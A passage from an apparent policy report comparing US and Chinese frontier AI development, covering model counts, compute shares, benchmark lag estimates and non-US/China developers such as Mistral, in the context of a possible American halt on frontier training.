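The number of leading AI developers in a country depends on how an analyst defines "leading." Some counts include Moonshot AI, the company behind Kimi K3, and others do not. The size of the American lead over China depends just as much on how it is measured, and published estimates range from about six weeks to more than a year.

### Notable models, high scores and large training runs

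Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey, counts 50 "notable" models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea. Britain, Canada, France and Hong Kong had one each. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, for reasons such as a record result, historical importance or frequent citation. The report counts a model for every country where one of its authors works, so some models are counted more than once.

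The world total on this list fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Releases fell in every major region in 2025, so the 2024 count must have been above 50 for the United States and above 30 for China. Epoch AI keeps adding older models, so these figures may not match those in earlier editions of the survey.

A notable model is not necessarily a frontier model. In 2025 the University of Illinois had three notable models, as many as Meta, ByteDance or Moonshot, and LG of South Korea had four, as many as DeepSeek. Companies that release models frequently also rank high on this count. OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11) account for 42 of the 95.

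A stricter count includes only the models with record scores. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the ability score that best explains each model's results. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has come from the United States, so China's count is zero for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The data run to about the end of 2025.

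A looser rule counts every developer with a model within a set distance of the best score. At the end of 2025 the best score was 154.0, for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had models within 5 points of it. Widening the distance to 8 points adds xAI, and widening it to 10 adds Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The number of Chinese developers goes from zero to three between 8 and 10 points, a 2-point difference that is smaller than the uncertainty in a single score. For example, Epoch AI gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145.3, with a range from 139.8 to 153.2.

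The United States has a larger lead when models are counted by the size of their training runs. Epoch AI estimates that at least four American models of 2025 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5, Grok 3 and Grok 4. It lists one such Chinese model, Qwen3-Max, and marks that estimate as speculative. Only xAI's two Grok models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but that threshold is a poor way to identify the leaders, since Grok 4 took an estimated seven times as much computation as GPT-5, or more, and scored lower, at 147.4 against 150.0. Epoch AI has no estimate for Google's models or for most of Anthropic's, so the true American counts are probably higher.

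| Where the line falls | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2024 | More than 50 | More than 30 |
| Notable models | 2025 | 50 | 30 |
| Developers of a record ECI score | 2023 to 2025 | All | None |
| Developers within 5 ECI points of the best | End of 2025 | 3 | 0 |
| Developers within 10 ECI points of the best | End of 2025 | 4 | 3 |
| Models trained with over 10²⁵ FLOP | 2025 | At least 4 | At least 1 |
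| Models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 | At least 2 | None known |
| Three highest scores on Artificial Analysis's index | July 2026 | 2 | 1 |

The last row comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a blogger's analysis written just after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3 third on its own index, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The blogger calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, against 160 for Fable 5. A cutoff 5 points below Fable 5 would have included Moonshot, although the same rule excluded every Chinese developer seven months earlier.

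The number of Chinese companies at the country's domestic frontier is also growing, according to a November 2025 review of an earlier Moonshot model by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2025), the US government's AI testing office. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counted three leading frontier developers in the United States and a changing group of dozens in China. The US government could stop nearly all American frontier training by ordering about five companies to halt, whereas the failure of any one Chinese developer would make little difference to the others.

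### How much compute the frontier developers use

OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The estimate is based on OpenAI's disclosures of the electric power of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed a mix of Nvidia chips and converted these figures into the equivalent of about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 chips. Reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025 give a similar estimate.

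OpenAI's share depends on how many of the world's chips were working. If new chips take three months to install, about 16 million H100e were running and OpenAI had 11% of them. If installation takes six months, the total drops to 12 million and OpenAI's share rises to 14%. Neither share includes the chips Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might raise OpenAI's total by a quarter.

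Evidence on the other developers is thinner.

| Developer | Compute at the end of 2025 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1.7 million H100e | Disclosed power capacity |
| Anthropic | 1 million H100e or more | An OpenAI memo, and one Indiana campus with about 500,000 |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 H100e | Its known data centres in Memphis |
| Google DeepMind | Slightly under half of Google's 4 million or so working H100e | Google's statement that about half its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business |
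| Meta's frontier laboratory | Perhaps half of the 2.3 million H100e Meta owned | Outside estimates of the split with advertising and content ranking |

These five probably have more compute than any other developers, and Epoch AI concludes that together they used less than half of the world's total. Its component estimates add up to about 35 to 45%. If American companies own about three-quarters of the world's compute, the five used roughly 47 to 60% of American-owned compute.

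Much of that compute served customers. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, cites SemiAnalysis estimates of how OpenAI and Anthropic divide their combined compute. Pre-training, the long initial run on text from the internet, took 67% in early 2024 and is projected to take 7% by late 2026. Post-training, which refines the model afterwards, is projected to rise from 5% to 55%, so the two together would take 62%. If all five developers divided their chips this way, frontier training would use about a third of American-owned compute, and a ban on it would leave the other two-thirds running as before. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different dates.

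By the same estimates, a law that capped only the pre-training run would cover 7% of these companies' compute. It would not restrict post-training, where most of the recent improvement comes from.

Frontier developers' share of the world's compute is rising. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. In a deliberately simple projection by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and have about 80% after five. Anthropic increased its share in 2026 by renting all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100 equivalents. A halt at the end of the decade could therefore idle a much larger part of the world's chips than a halt now.

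### Measuring the lag

Chinese models trailed American ones on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag for each Chinese model is the time since an American model first reached the same score.

Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July 2025. The first American model to beat that score was OpenAI's o3, with 146.8. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, so Qwen3 was seven months behind counting from the announcement, or three months counting from the release.

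The US government's own tests gave a slightly longer lag. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It treated each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving each of the five fields equal weight, and put the models on a scale where 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

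In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 performed like GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model appeared about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks before seeing results, and two of them used tasks that developers could not have trained on. The gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 was largest on private or hard tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek V4 scored 44% on CAISI's unpublished software test, but they scored 99% and 96% on a mathematics competition.

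Kimi K3 trailed by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, but scaling01 calculated a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months on Artificial Analysis's index. The blogger thinks that index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability, because tasks for AI agents and short programming jobs make up 58% of its weighting. The 35 benchmarks Moonshot selected included no cybersecurity tests and few mathematics tests. Kimi K3 still trailed a seven-month-old American model on Epoch AI's difficult mathematics problems.

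The differences are widest in cybersecurity tests. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI reached a similar estimate for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it judged about as skilled in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then about four months old.

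Kimi K3 was stronger than GLM-5.2, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still put it well below the best American models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in browser software, it never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what the public can get them to do.

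The gap between American and Chinese models looks smallest on Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford found a 2.7% gap, and Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) quotes Stanford's conclusion that the gap "has effectively closed". Heffernan gives the underlying ratings for March 2026, which were 1,503 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the best Chinese model.

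The 39-point gap between the American and Chinese models on Arena means, on the usual chess formula, that users would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. Ordinary users apparently see little difference in everyday conversations. A percentage is the wrong way to express the gap because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The ratings also don't measure how many months a Chinese developer would need to build the American model.

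The latest measurements suggest that the lag has not shrunk much. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a Tom's Hardware analysis from late November, Ahmed (2026) reports a lag of six to seven months on the ECI and warns that it could reach nine. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. In July, Axios had reported in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the gap had closed, after Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of web-page programming.

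| Measure | Date | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | scaling01 |
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About 2 months | CAISI |
| Cybersecurity tests, two Chinese models | 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Clark |
| ECI, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | scaling01 |
| ECI, latest reading | November 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Ahmed |
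| ECI, average (range) | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| CAISI's benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| ECI trend, time to match Mythos Preview | From April 2026 | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) | scaling01 |

### Why the estimates run from weeks to more than a year

Developers choose benchmarks that make their models look good, and easy tests hide differences in ability. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, and most of them built one that worked perfectly. Prices ranged from $4.08 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max to $48.99 for Fable 5, but the test hardly distinguished the models by ability.

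The lag also depends on when it is measured. It is smallest on the day a Chinese company releases a model, then grows by a month every month until the next release. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, and the Axios headline and the shortest estimates date from the following days. An average over several years avoids this problem but can hide a recent change.

Estimates of how far Chinese developers trail American ones differ most by whether they look backward or forward. Most measure how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese one. A forward-looking estimate projects how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American model, so it would grow if an American company released something far better tomorrow, while the backward-looking estimate would not change. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the blogger estimates its ECI score at 161. If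 the Chinese trend continues, a Chinese model would match that score in March 2027, 11 months later, although Kimi K3 was only about five months behind by the usual backward-looking measure.

The forward-looking figure is closer to what would happen in a halt, because the best American model would stay the same while others caught up. But it is extrapolated from a trend that formed while Chinese developers could learn from each new American model.

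The lag in months can shrink without the follower getting any closer in capability if American progress speeds up, because the same gap then takes fewer months to cross. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by only four months, but Epoch AI measures the average gap at 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Alibaba's best model trailed Google's by nearly 9 points at the end of 2025, so the gap in points hardly changed.

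Six to eight months is the most reasonable range for Chinese models' usual lag when judging a halt. It rests on two indices that combine many benchmarks, and the government's tests include some that developers could not prepare for. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were several months or more behind, which is vaguer but consistent with this range. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3% and calls it the lowest on record, but this looks like the same kind of percentage as Stanford's and has the same weakness.

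### The puzzle of the small gap

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026), a podcast transcript, reports an estimate that the United States has 16 times China's AI computing power and that this alone should put Chinese developers about 13 months behind. The measured lag was six and a half months.

A short calculation gives nearly the same 13 months. Let g be the yearly growth in the frontier's effective compute, which is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute, equally good algorithms and the same growth rate reaches the leader's present level after

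lag = log R / log g years.

The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, and Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, so effective compute grows about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a sixteenfold compute gap between American and Chinese developers would produce a lag of about 13 months. A lag of six and a half months would correspond to a gap of about fourfold, so Chinese developers are doing as well as if they had four times the compute they appear to have.

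Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. The same formula gives 11 months for R = 10, or 20 months if algorithms are left out. The observed lag is shorter than either figure.

Part of the explanation may be that China has more compute than the 16-fold ratio implies. Counting smuggled chips cuts the ratio to about 8, which shortens the expected lag to 10 months. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data to about 300 rented servers over the internet could have taken months. In 2026, Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits.

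The AI Futures Project, like CSIS, compares the compute concentrated in single projects, not national totals. It estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1%. OpenAI therefore had 5 to 10 times as much compute as DeepSeek, not 16 times, and the formula gives a lag of 8 to 11 months.

This explains some of the puzzle, though probably not most of it. Chinese compute is also scattered, and start-ups have little of it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Concentration matters more as something China could do later. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, Beijing gathers two-thirds of the country's compute into one national project. If China has 9% of the world's compute, such a project would have 6%, compared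 with the 10 to 15% that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. The formula then gives a lag of two and a half to four and a half months. The project could keep growing after an American halt, which would stop OpenAI's training.

Following also costs less than leading, because the leader pays for the experiments that fail, while a follower can often tell from a published paper or a finished product which direction worked. The AI Futures Project thinks ideas leak this way constantly, in all directions, and that this explains why the big companies in both countries stay within a year or so of each other. Chinese developers also learn from one another. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, links the openness of Chinese companies, most of which publish details of their models, to faster improvement across the whole group. Publishing lets these companies partly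 pool many small research budgets, and they would keep this benefit during an American halt.

Distillation is the most direct form of copying. According to 80,000 Hours, the Institute for Progress credits it with closing about half of the gap and considers it comparable to having four times as many chips. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping it, blames distillation and loopholes in export controls for the small gap, and believes that ending both could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. Kimi K3's weak cybersecurity results fit this explanation, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for them. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about other subjects.

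Skill probably accounts for some of the gap too, although the evidence conflicts. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's competence as the simplest explanation for how its fairly small model could match the leading public American ones. Z.ai has built language models since 2021, longer than almost anyone else. Astral Codex Ten disputes that Chinese models use compute more efficiently and attributes most such claims to mistakes in counting chips.

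One comparison in Epoch AI's table favours the Chinese side. Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025, and their training runs used an estimated 4.8 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Qwen3 scored 145.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 139.6. But OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b for free and had little reason to put its best methods into it.

Superior data is a less likely cause. Qian points out that developers in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet content, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and platforms such as WeChat block outside crawlers.

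The true gap may be larger than the measured one, because benchmarks cover only models that companies let others test. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. The blogger argues that American companies were holding back their strongest models for legal and safety reasons in mid-2026, and that longer safety testing delays American releases by perhaps another month. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, but they appear to spend less time testing them.

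Smuggled chips could account for a factor of about 2 in effective compute, the comparison between single companies for 1.6 to 3, and distillation for 4. Multiplied together, these come to at least 13, but only a factor of 4 needs explaining. Either some of the estimates are too high, or they overlap, or Chinese developers have handicaps that cancel part of the benefit, such as slower chips and less mature software. How much each factor contributes matters because an American halt would end the supply of new models to copy but leave Chinese developers with their smuggled chips and skill.

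## Developers outside the United States and China

In October 2026 the strongest AI model from outside the United States and China was Mistral Large 4, made by the Paris company Mistral. It scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's index, and the best American model scored 58. Neither an American ban nor a pact between Washington and Beijing would bind Mistral. Scher and colleagues expect the next closest developer to undermine a pact between the two countries within a couple of years. How soon that could happen depends on how far behind the developers in other countries are and how much they rely on American suppliers.

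### Three tests of a frontier-capable developer

A developer counts as frontier-capable here if it passes three tests.

1. Its newest model is at least as good as the best American model of a year earlier.
2. It has enough compute to train its next one. A reasonable minimum is 16,000 H100e, which could perform a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months at 40% of peak speed.
3. Its staff have trained a model with at least 100 billion weights, or parameters, from scratch.

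These thresholds are generous, because the largest training runs grow every year and developers also need chips for experiments beforehand. It is also easy to count machines that developers can't use for frontier training. For example, a supercomputer shared by hundreds of university groups may never be free for one large run. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes national supercomputers, private training clusters and cloud regions because each gives a different kind of access.

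| Country and developer | Best score, October 2026 | Compute | Experience with large models | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France: Mistral | 38 | About 9,500 H100e in the cluster that trained Large 4 | Large 4, 1 trillion parameters (2026) | About 1 year |
| United Kingdom: Google DeepMind | 53 | Up to 2.5 million H100e, owned by Alphabet | Gemini models | None |
| United Kingdom without Alphabet | Under 38 | About 5,400 H100e in the public Isambard-AI machine | DeepMind's staff, if they stayed | More than 1 year |
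| South Korea: LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage | Under 38 | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips promised in 2025 | SK Telecom's A.X K1, 519 billion (2026) | More than 1 year |
| Gulf: TII, G42, Humain | Under 38 | Stargate UAE, unfinished in November 2026 | TII's Falcon, 180 billion (2023) | More than 1 year |
| Canada: Cohere | Under 38 | Not given | Command A, 111 billion (2025) | More than 1 year |
| Israel: AI21 Labs | Under 38 | Not given | Jamba, 398 billion (2024) | More than 1 year |
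| Japan: Preferred Networks and others | Under 38 | About 6,100 H100e in the public ABCI 3.0 machine | PLaMo, 100 billion (2024) | More than 1 year |

The entries "under 38" are inferred from a ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* quotes Artificial Analysis calling Large 4 the "most intelligent model from outside the US and China", so every Korean, Emirati, Canadian, Israeli or Japanese model in the index must have scored lower. A model that Artificial Analysis had not tested could be better, though its developer would have a strong reason to submit it.

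Most of these countries pass the third test, so a lack of experienced staff is not what separates them from the frontier. Mistral comes close to passing the other two, and Google DeepMind is the only developer in the table that clearly passes either.

### How good Mistral Large 4 is

Mistral launched Large 4 as a public preview on 6 October 2026. It has about a trillion parameters, with about 50 billion active for any one piece of text. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) noted that Mistral called the model open while its documentation still listed the weights and licence as "coming soon". Stanciuc's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026) reported that the weights appeared on the American model-sharing site Hugging Face on 29 October.

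The preview's 38 points were a large improvement for Mistral. Xataka's *Mistral da su mayor salto hasta ahora* reports that its predecessor, Large 3, released in December 2025, scored 9 on the same version of the index. At least five Chinese open-weight models still scored higher than the preview. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, scored 42 with about a third as many parameters and cost about a quarter as much to run per task. Model size alone therefore does not explain why Mistral trails the Chinese companies.

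Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index at the end of October with harder and mostly private tests, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on both versions at the time, scored 58 on each. Mistral's Large 4 fell to 26, which widened its gap to Opus 5.5 from 20 points to 32, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The two best open-weight models, both Chinese, scored 32 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Mistral's next-best model scored 5, so the company's standing depends on Large 4.

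Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. It gave the released version three more weeks of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and reports that this raised the model's score on a test of computer-terminal tasks from 28% to 41%. The extra training raised its score on the full index by one point, from 25 to 26.

The coding claim is doubtful too. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes, Mistral reports 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. But Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software and measured 28% for a newer version of the DeepSeek model. Mistral also reports that in blind comparisons of coding answers, graders preferred Opus 5.5, the leading American model, to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

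Large 4 did best in cybersecurity. It scored 82% on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it, and Mistral says no other model scored higher. But Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about zero because they refused the task, so the result is weak evidence of which model is more capable. On the wider cybersecurity index, the released version of Large 4 scored 51%, behind Chinese models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek.

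### About a year behind

An index score does not translate directly into months, but a comparison with a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gives a minimum for Large 4's lag. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026 and trailed the American frontier by 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so it was about as good as the best American models of February or early March. Large 4 came out in October and scored lower than Kimi K3 (38 against 44), which puts it at least seven months behind the American frontier.

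Large 4 scored two points more than the August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI had found the April version of that model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. If the August version was no worse than the April one, Large 4 was at most 14 months behind. The method combines three sets of tests on which a model can rank differently, but about a year is a fair central estimate of the lag. Large 4 is therefore almost exactly at the threshold for the first test.

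The frontier has since advanced. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index in November.

### Where Mistral trained it, on whose chips and with whose money

Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch in its own European data centres, on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. These chips come to about 9,500 H100e, at 2.5 H100e each. Huawei's Horinger site has more than eight times as much compute, and Colossus 2 had about 155 times as much at the end of November.

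At 40% of peak speed, Mistral's cluster would need about five months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so it fails the second test. The company may own other chips it could add. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open-source AI model* puts the cluster that trained Large 3 at about 3,000 H200s, or 3,000 H100e, so compute roughly tripled between the two models. *Mistral Large 4* (ten Houten, 2026) reports that Mistral plans a gigawatt of capacity by 2030, but Colossus 2 already had almost that much power in 2026.

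Mistral AI's funding came from both Europe and the United States. Timelines' *Timeline of Mistral AI* records a first round of €105 million in June 2023. The investors included the American venture capital firm Lightspeed, former Google head Eric Schmidt, the French billionaire Xavier Niel and the French advertising company JCDecaux. In September 2025, the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML provided €1.3 billion of a €1.7 billion round that also included Nvidia and several American funds. Investors' money and customers' payments go into the same accounts, so outsiders cannot tell whose money bought the 3,800 chips.

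Mistral's founders previously worked at Google DeepMind and Meta. By January 2024, according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*, the company had also hired more than half of the team behind LLaMA, Meta's first widely used open-weight language model.

### What Mistral would lose, and what it could do

The main kinds of American support for Mistral are chips, cloud services, investment and published models. If the US government withdrew them to stop the company, each loss would have a different effect.

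Losing access to new chips would do the most damage, because Huawei could not supply replacements. The existing 3,800 chips would keep working, so Mistral could keep improving Large 4 and train another model of similar size, but it could not build its gigawatt of computing capacity. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take the existing cluster more than two years, by which time many of the chips would be near the end of their useful lives.

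Mistral would lose customers if it lost access to American cloud services. *Mistral Unveils Next Generation Models for NVIDIA Platforms* reports that Amazon, Microsoft and IBM offered the previous generation of its models on their platforms. Training would continue because it takes place in Mistral's own data centres, which also serve the preview of Large 4.

American investors cannot take back money that Mistral has already spent, and ASML's investment suggests that European companies could replace some of their future funding. Published models are the least certain of the four. Mistral says it trained Large 4 from scratch, meaning it did not start from another developer's weights, but it could still have learned from American papers or from text that other models wrote. Mistral could in any case keep every paper and open model it had already downloaded, and Chinese developers would go on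 publishing new ones.

But if the United States halted its own developers and left its suppliers free to trade, the halt could speed up Mistral, the strongest developer outside the United States and China, by freeing chips for it to rent. Building a site the size of Horinger would cost about $2.6 billion at Colossus 2's cost per unit of compute, which is more than Mistral raised in its 2025 round, so renting would be easier. The five American hyperscalers owned about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 1% of that would be 15 times the cluster that trained Large 4. On Gan's square-root assumption, that would make Mistral's research almost four times as fast.

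If the United States halted frontier development, Mistral would need roughly one to two years to match today's best models, provided American chips kept arriving. The formula that links a compute gap to a lag gives about two years, based on Mistral's 9,500 H100e and the 1.7 million that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This overstates the gap, because OpenAI's total includes chips that serve customers. The measured lag is about a year, but this may understate the time needed, because Mistral could no longer learn from new American models. Without American chips, Mistral might not match today's best models this decade.

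### Google DeepMind's London staff

DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, makes the Gemini models, and their scores place it at the frontier. Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 in October on the older version of the index, level with GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS reports that in November Fable 5.2 overtook another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, to take first place. No other developer headquartered outside the United States and China scores close to DeepMind.

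National statistics mostly credit DeepMind's work to the United States, and Stanford HAI counts the lab's models under Google. This is right for the purposes of a halt, because American law can bind Alphabet.

If Alphabet withdrew, DeepMind's researchers in Britain would keep only their knowledge and what others had published. Britain could offer them Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to an H100. DeepMind had up to 460 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The researchers would also have to find investors in a much smaller market. Prabhakar and colleagues cite 2024 figures of $4.5 billion for private AI investment in Britain and $109.1 billion in the United States.

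Mistral is the best guide to how long such a group would need. Its founders left American-owned laboratories, hired experienced colleagues, and had American chips and investors from the start. The company took three and a half years to come within about a year of the frontier. A larger group leaving DeepMind, with a government paying for its chips, might do better.

Other American companies have research staff abroad. Meta has a laboratory in Paris, OpenAI and Anthropic have offices in London, and Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, works partly from Tel Aviv. These offices depend on their parent companies for chips, as DeepMind does. The host countries gain people who know how to train large models, but they would lose the offices' other benefits if the parent companies left.

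### National programmes in Asia

South Korea has the most ambitious government programme in this group. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage and the games company NC, to build models from scratch that would reach 95% of the performance of the world's best. The government supplies chips and data and eliminates teams in stages. In January 2026 it dropped NC and Naver. Naver, though a large and experienced company, had reused a component from Qwen, a Chinese model made by Alibaba, instead of training its own. The ministry considered this incompatible with building an independent Korean model.

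Korean developers produced more notable models in 2025 than developers in any other country except the United States and China. No Korean developer had reached Mistral's score by October 2026, so the programme was still far from its 95% target.

Their access to chips depends on Nvidia, which agreed in October 2025 to supply South Korea with more than 260,000. Much of that supply is for Samsung, Hyundai and other manufacturers, but even a tenth of the chips would provide about 65,000 H100e of computing power, four times the minimum in the second test. Korea could not train at that scale without American chips, because it has no domestic substitute. But Nvidia's chips need Korean memory, so an American government that cut Korea off would put its own memory supply at risk, which gives Korea some leverage.

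Japan's government has subsidised compute for domestic developers since 2024. It also has ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A single team using the whole machine would need about eight months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but many researchers share it. Private companies are more likely to produce strong models, since industry alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's 2025 count and academia alone produced one.

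Some public programmes are small compared with American private spending. Singapore's government has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years, or about S$200 million a year. The five American hyperscalers were projected to spend roughly that much every two hours in 2026.

### The Gulf, Canada and Israel

Money is the smallest constraint on AI developers in the Gulf. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023 and was then among the leading publishers of open-weight models. It trained the model on Amazon's cloud, using up to 4,096 chips at once. G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen and released it in 2025. Humain, owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, was founded only in 2025.

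If the United States withdrew, TII would lose the kind of cloud service it used for Falcon, and G42 would be left with its existing chips and with Chinese models to build on. If chips kept arriving, the Gulf states could afford many clusters larger than Mistral's. They would find it harder to attract enough people who have trained models near the frontier. Stargate UAE would do little for local developers, because OpenAI is to be its main user.

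Cohere, in Toronto, was founded by former Google researchers and sells models to businesses. Nvidia is among its investors, and in 2024 the Canadian government promised it up to C$240 million for compute. That would buy around 5,500 H100s at about $31,000 each if all the money went to chips. Cohere would therefore need much more money to pass the second test, even if American suppliers were willing to sell to it. If they were not, it would also lose its chip supply and some of its backers.

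AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, has trained a model with 398 billion parameters, but most of Israel's AI strength is elsewhere, including at the large engineering centres of American companies such as Nvidia. An American withdrawal would affect those centres first. Some of their engineers would be valuable to an Israeli developer, but it would still have no domestic source of chips.

Every developer that scored below Mistral is more than a year behind American developers, and a gap of two or three years would not be surprising. The scores do not allow a closer estimate because they rank the models but do not show when American developers reached the same scores. A well-funded team can also close the gap quickly. Mistral went from 9 points to 38 in ten months.

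## AI researchers: where they work and whether they would move

More authors at the leading AI conference now work in China than in the United States, but American companies still employ most of the people who have trained the strongest models. A halt could stop American chips from training new models, but the researchers who used them could take jobs in other countries. Mistral, whose founders had left American-owned laboratories, came within about a year of the frontier.

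### Counting the authors of conference papers

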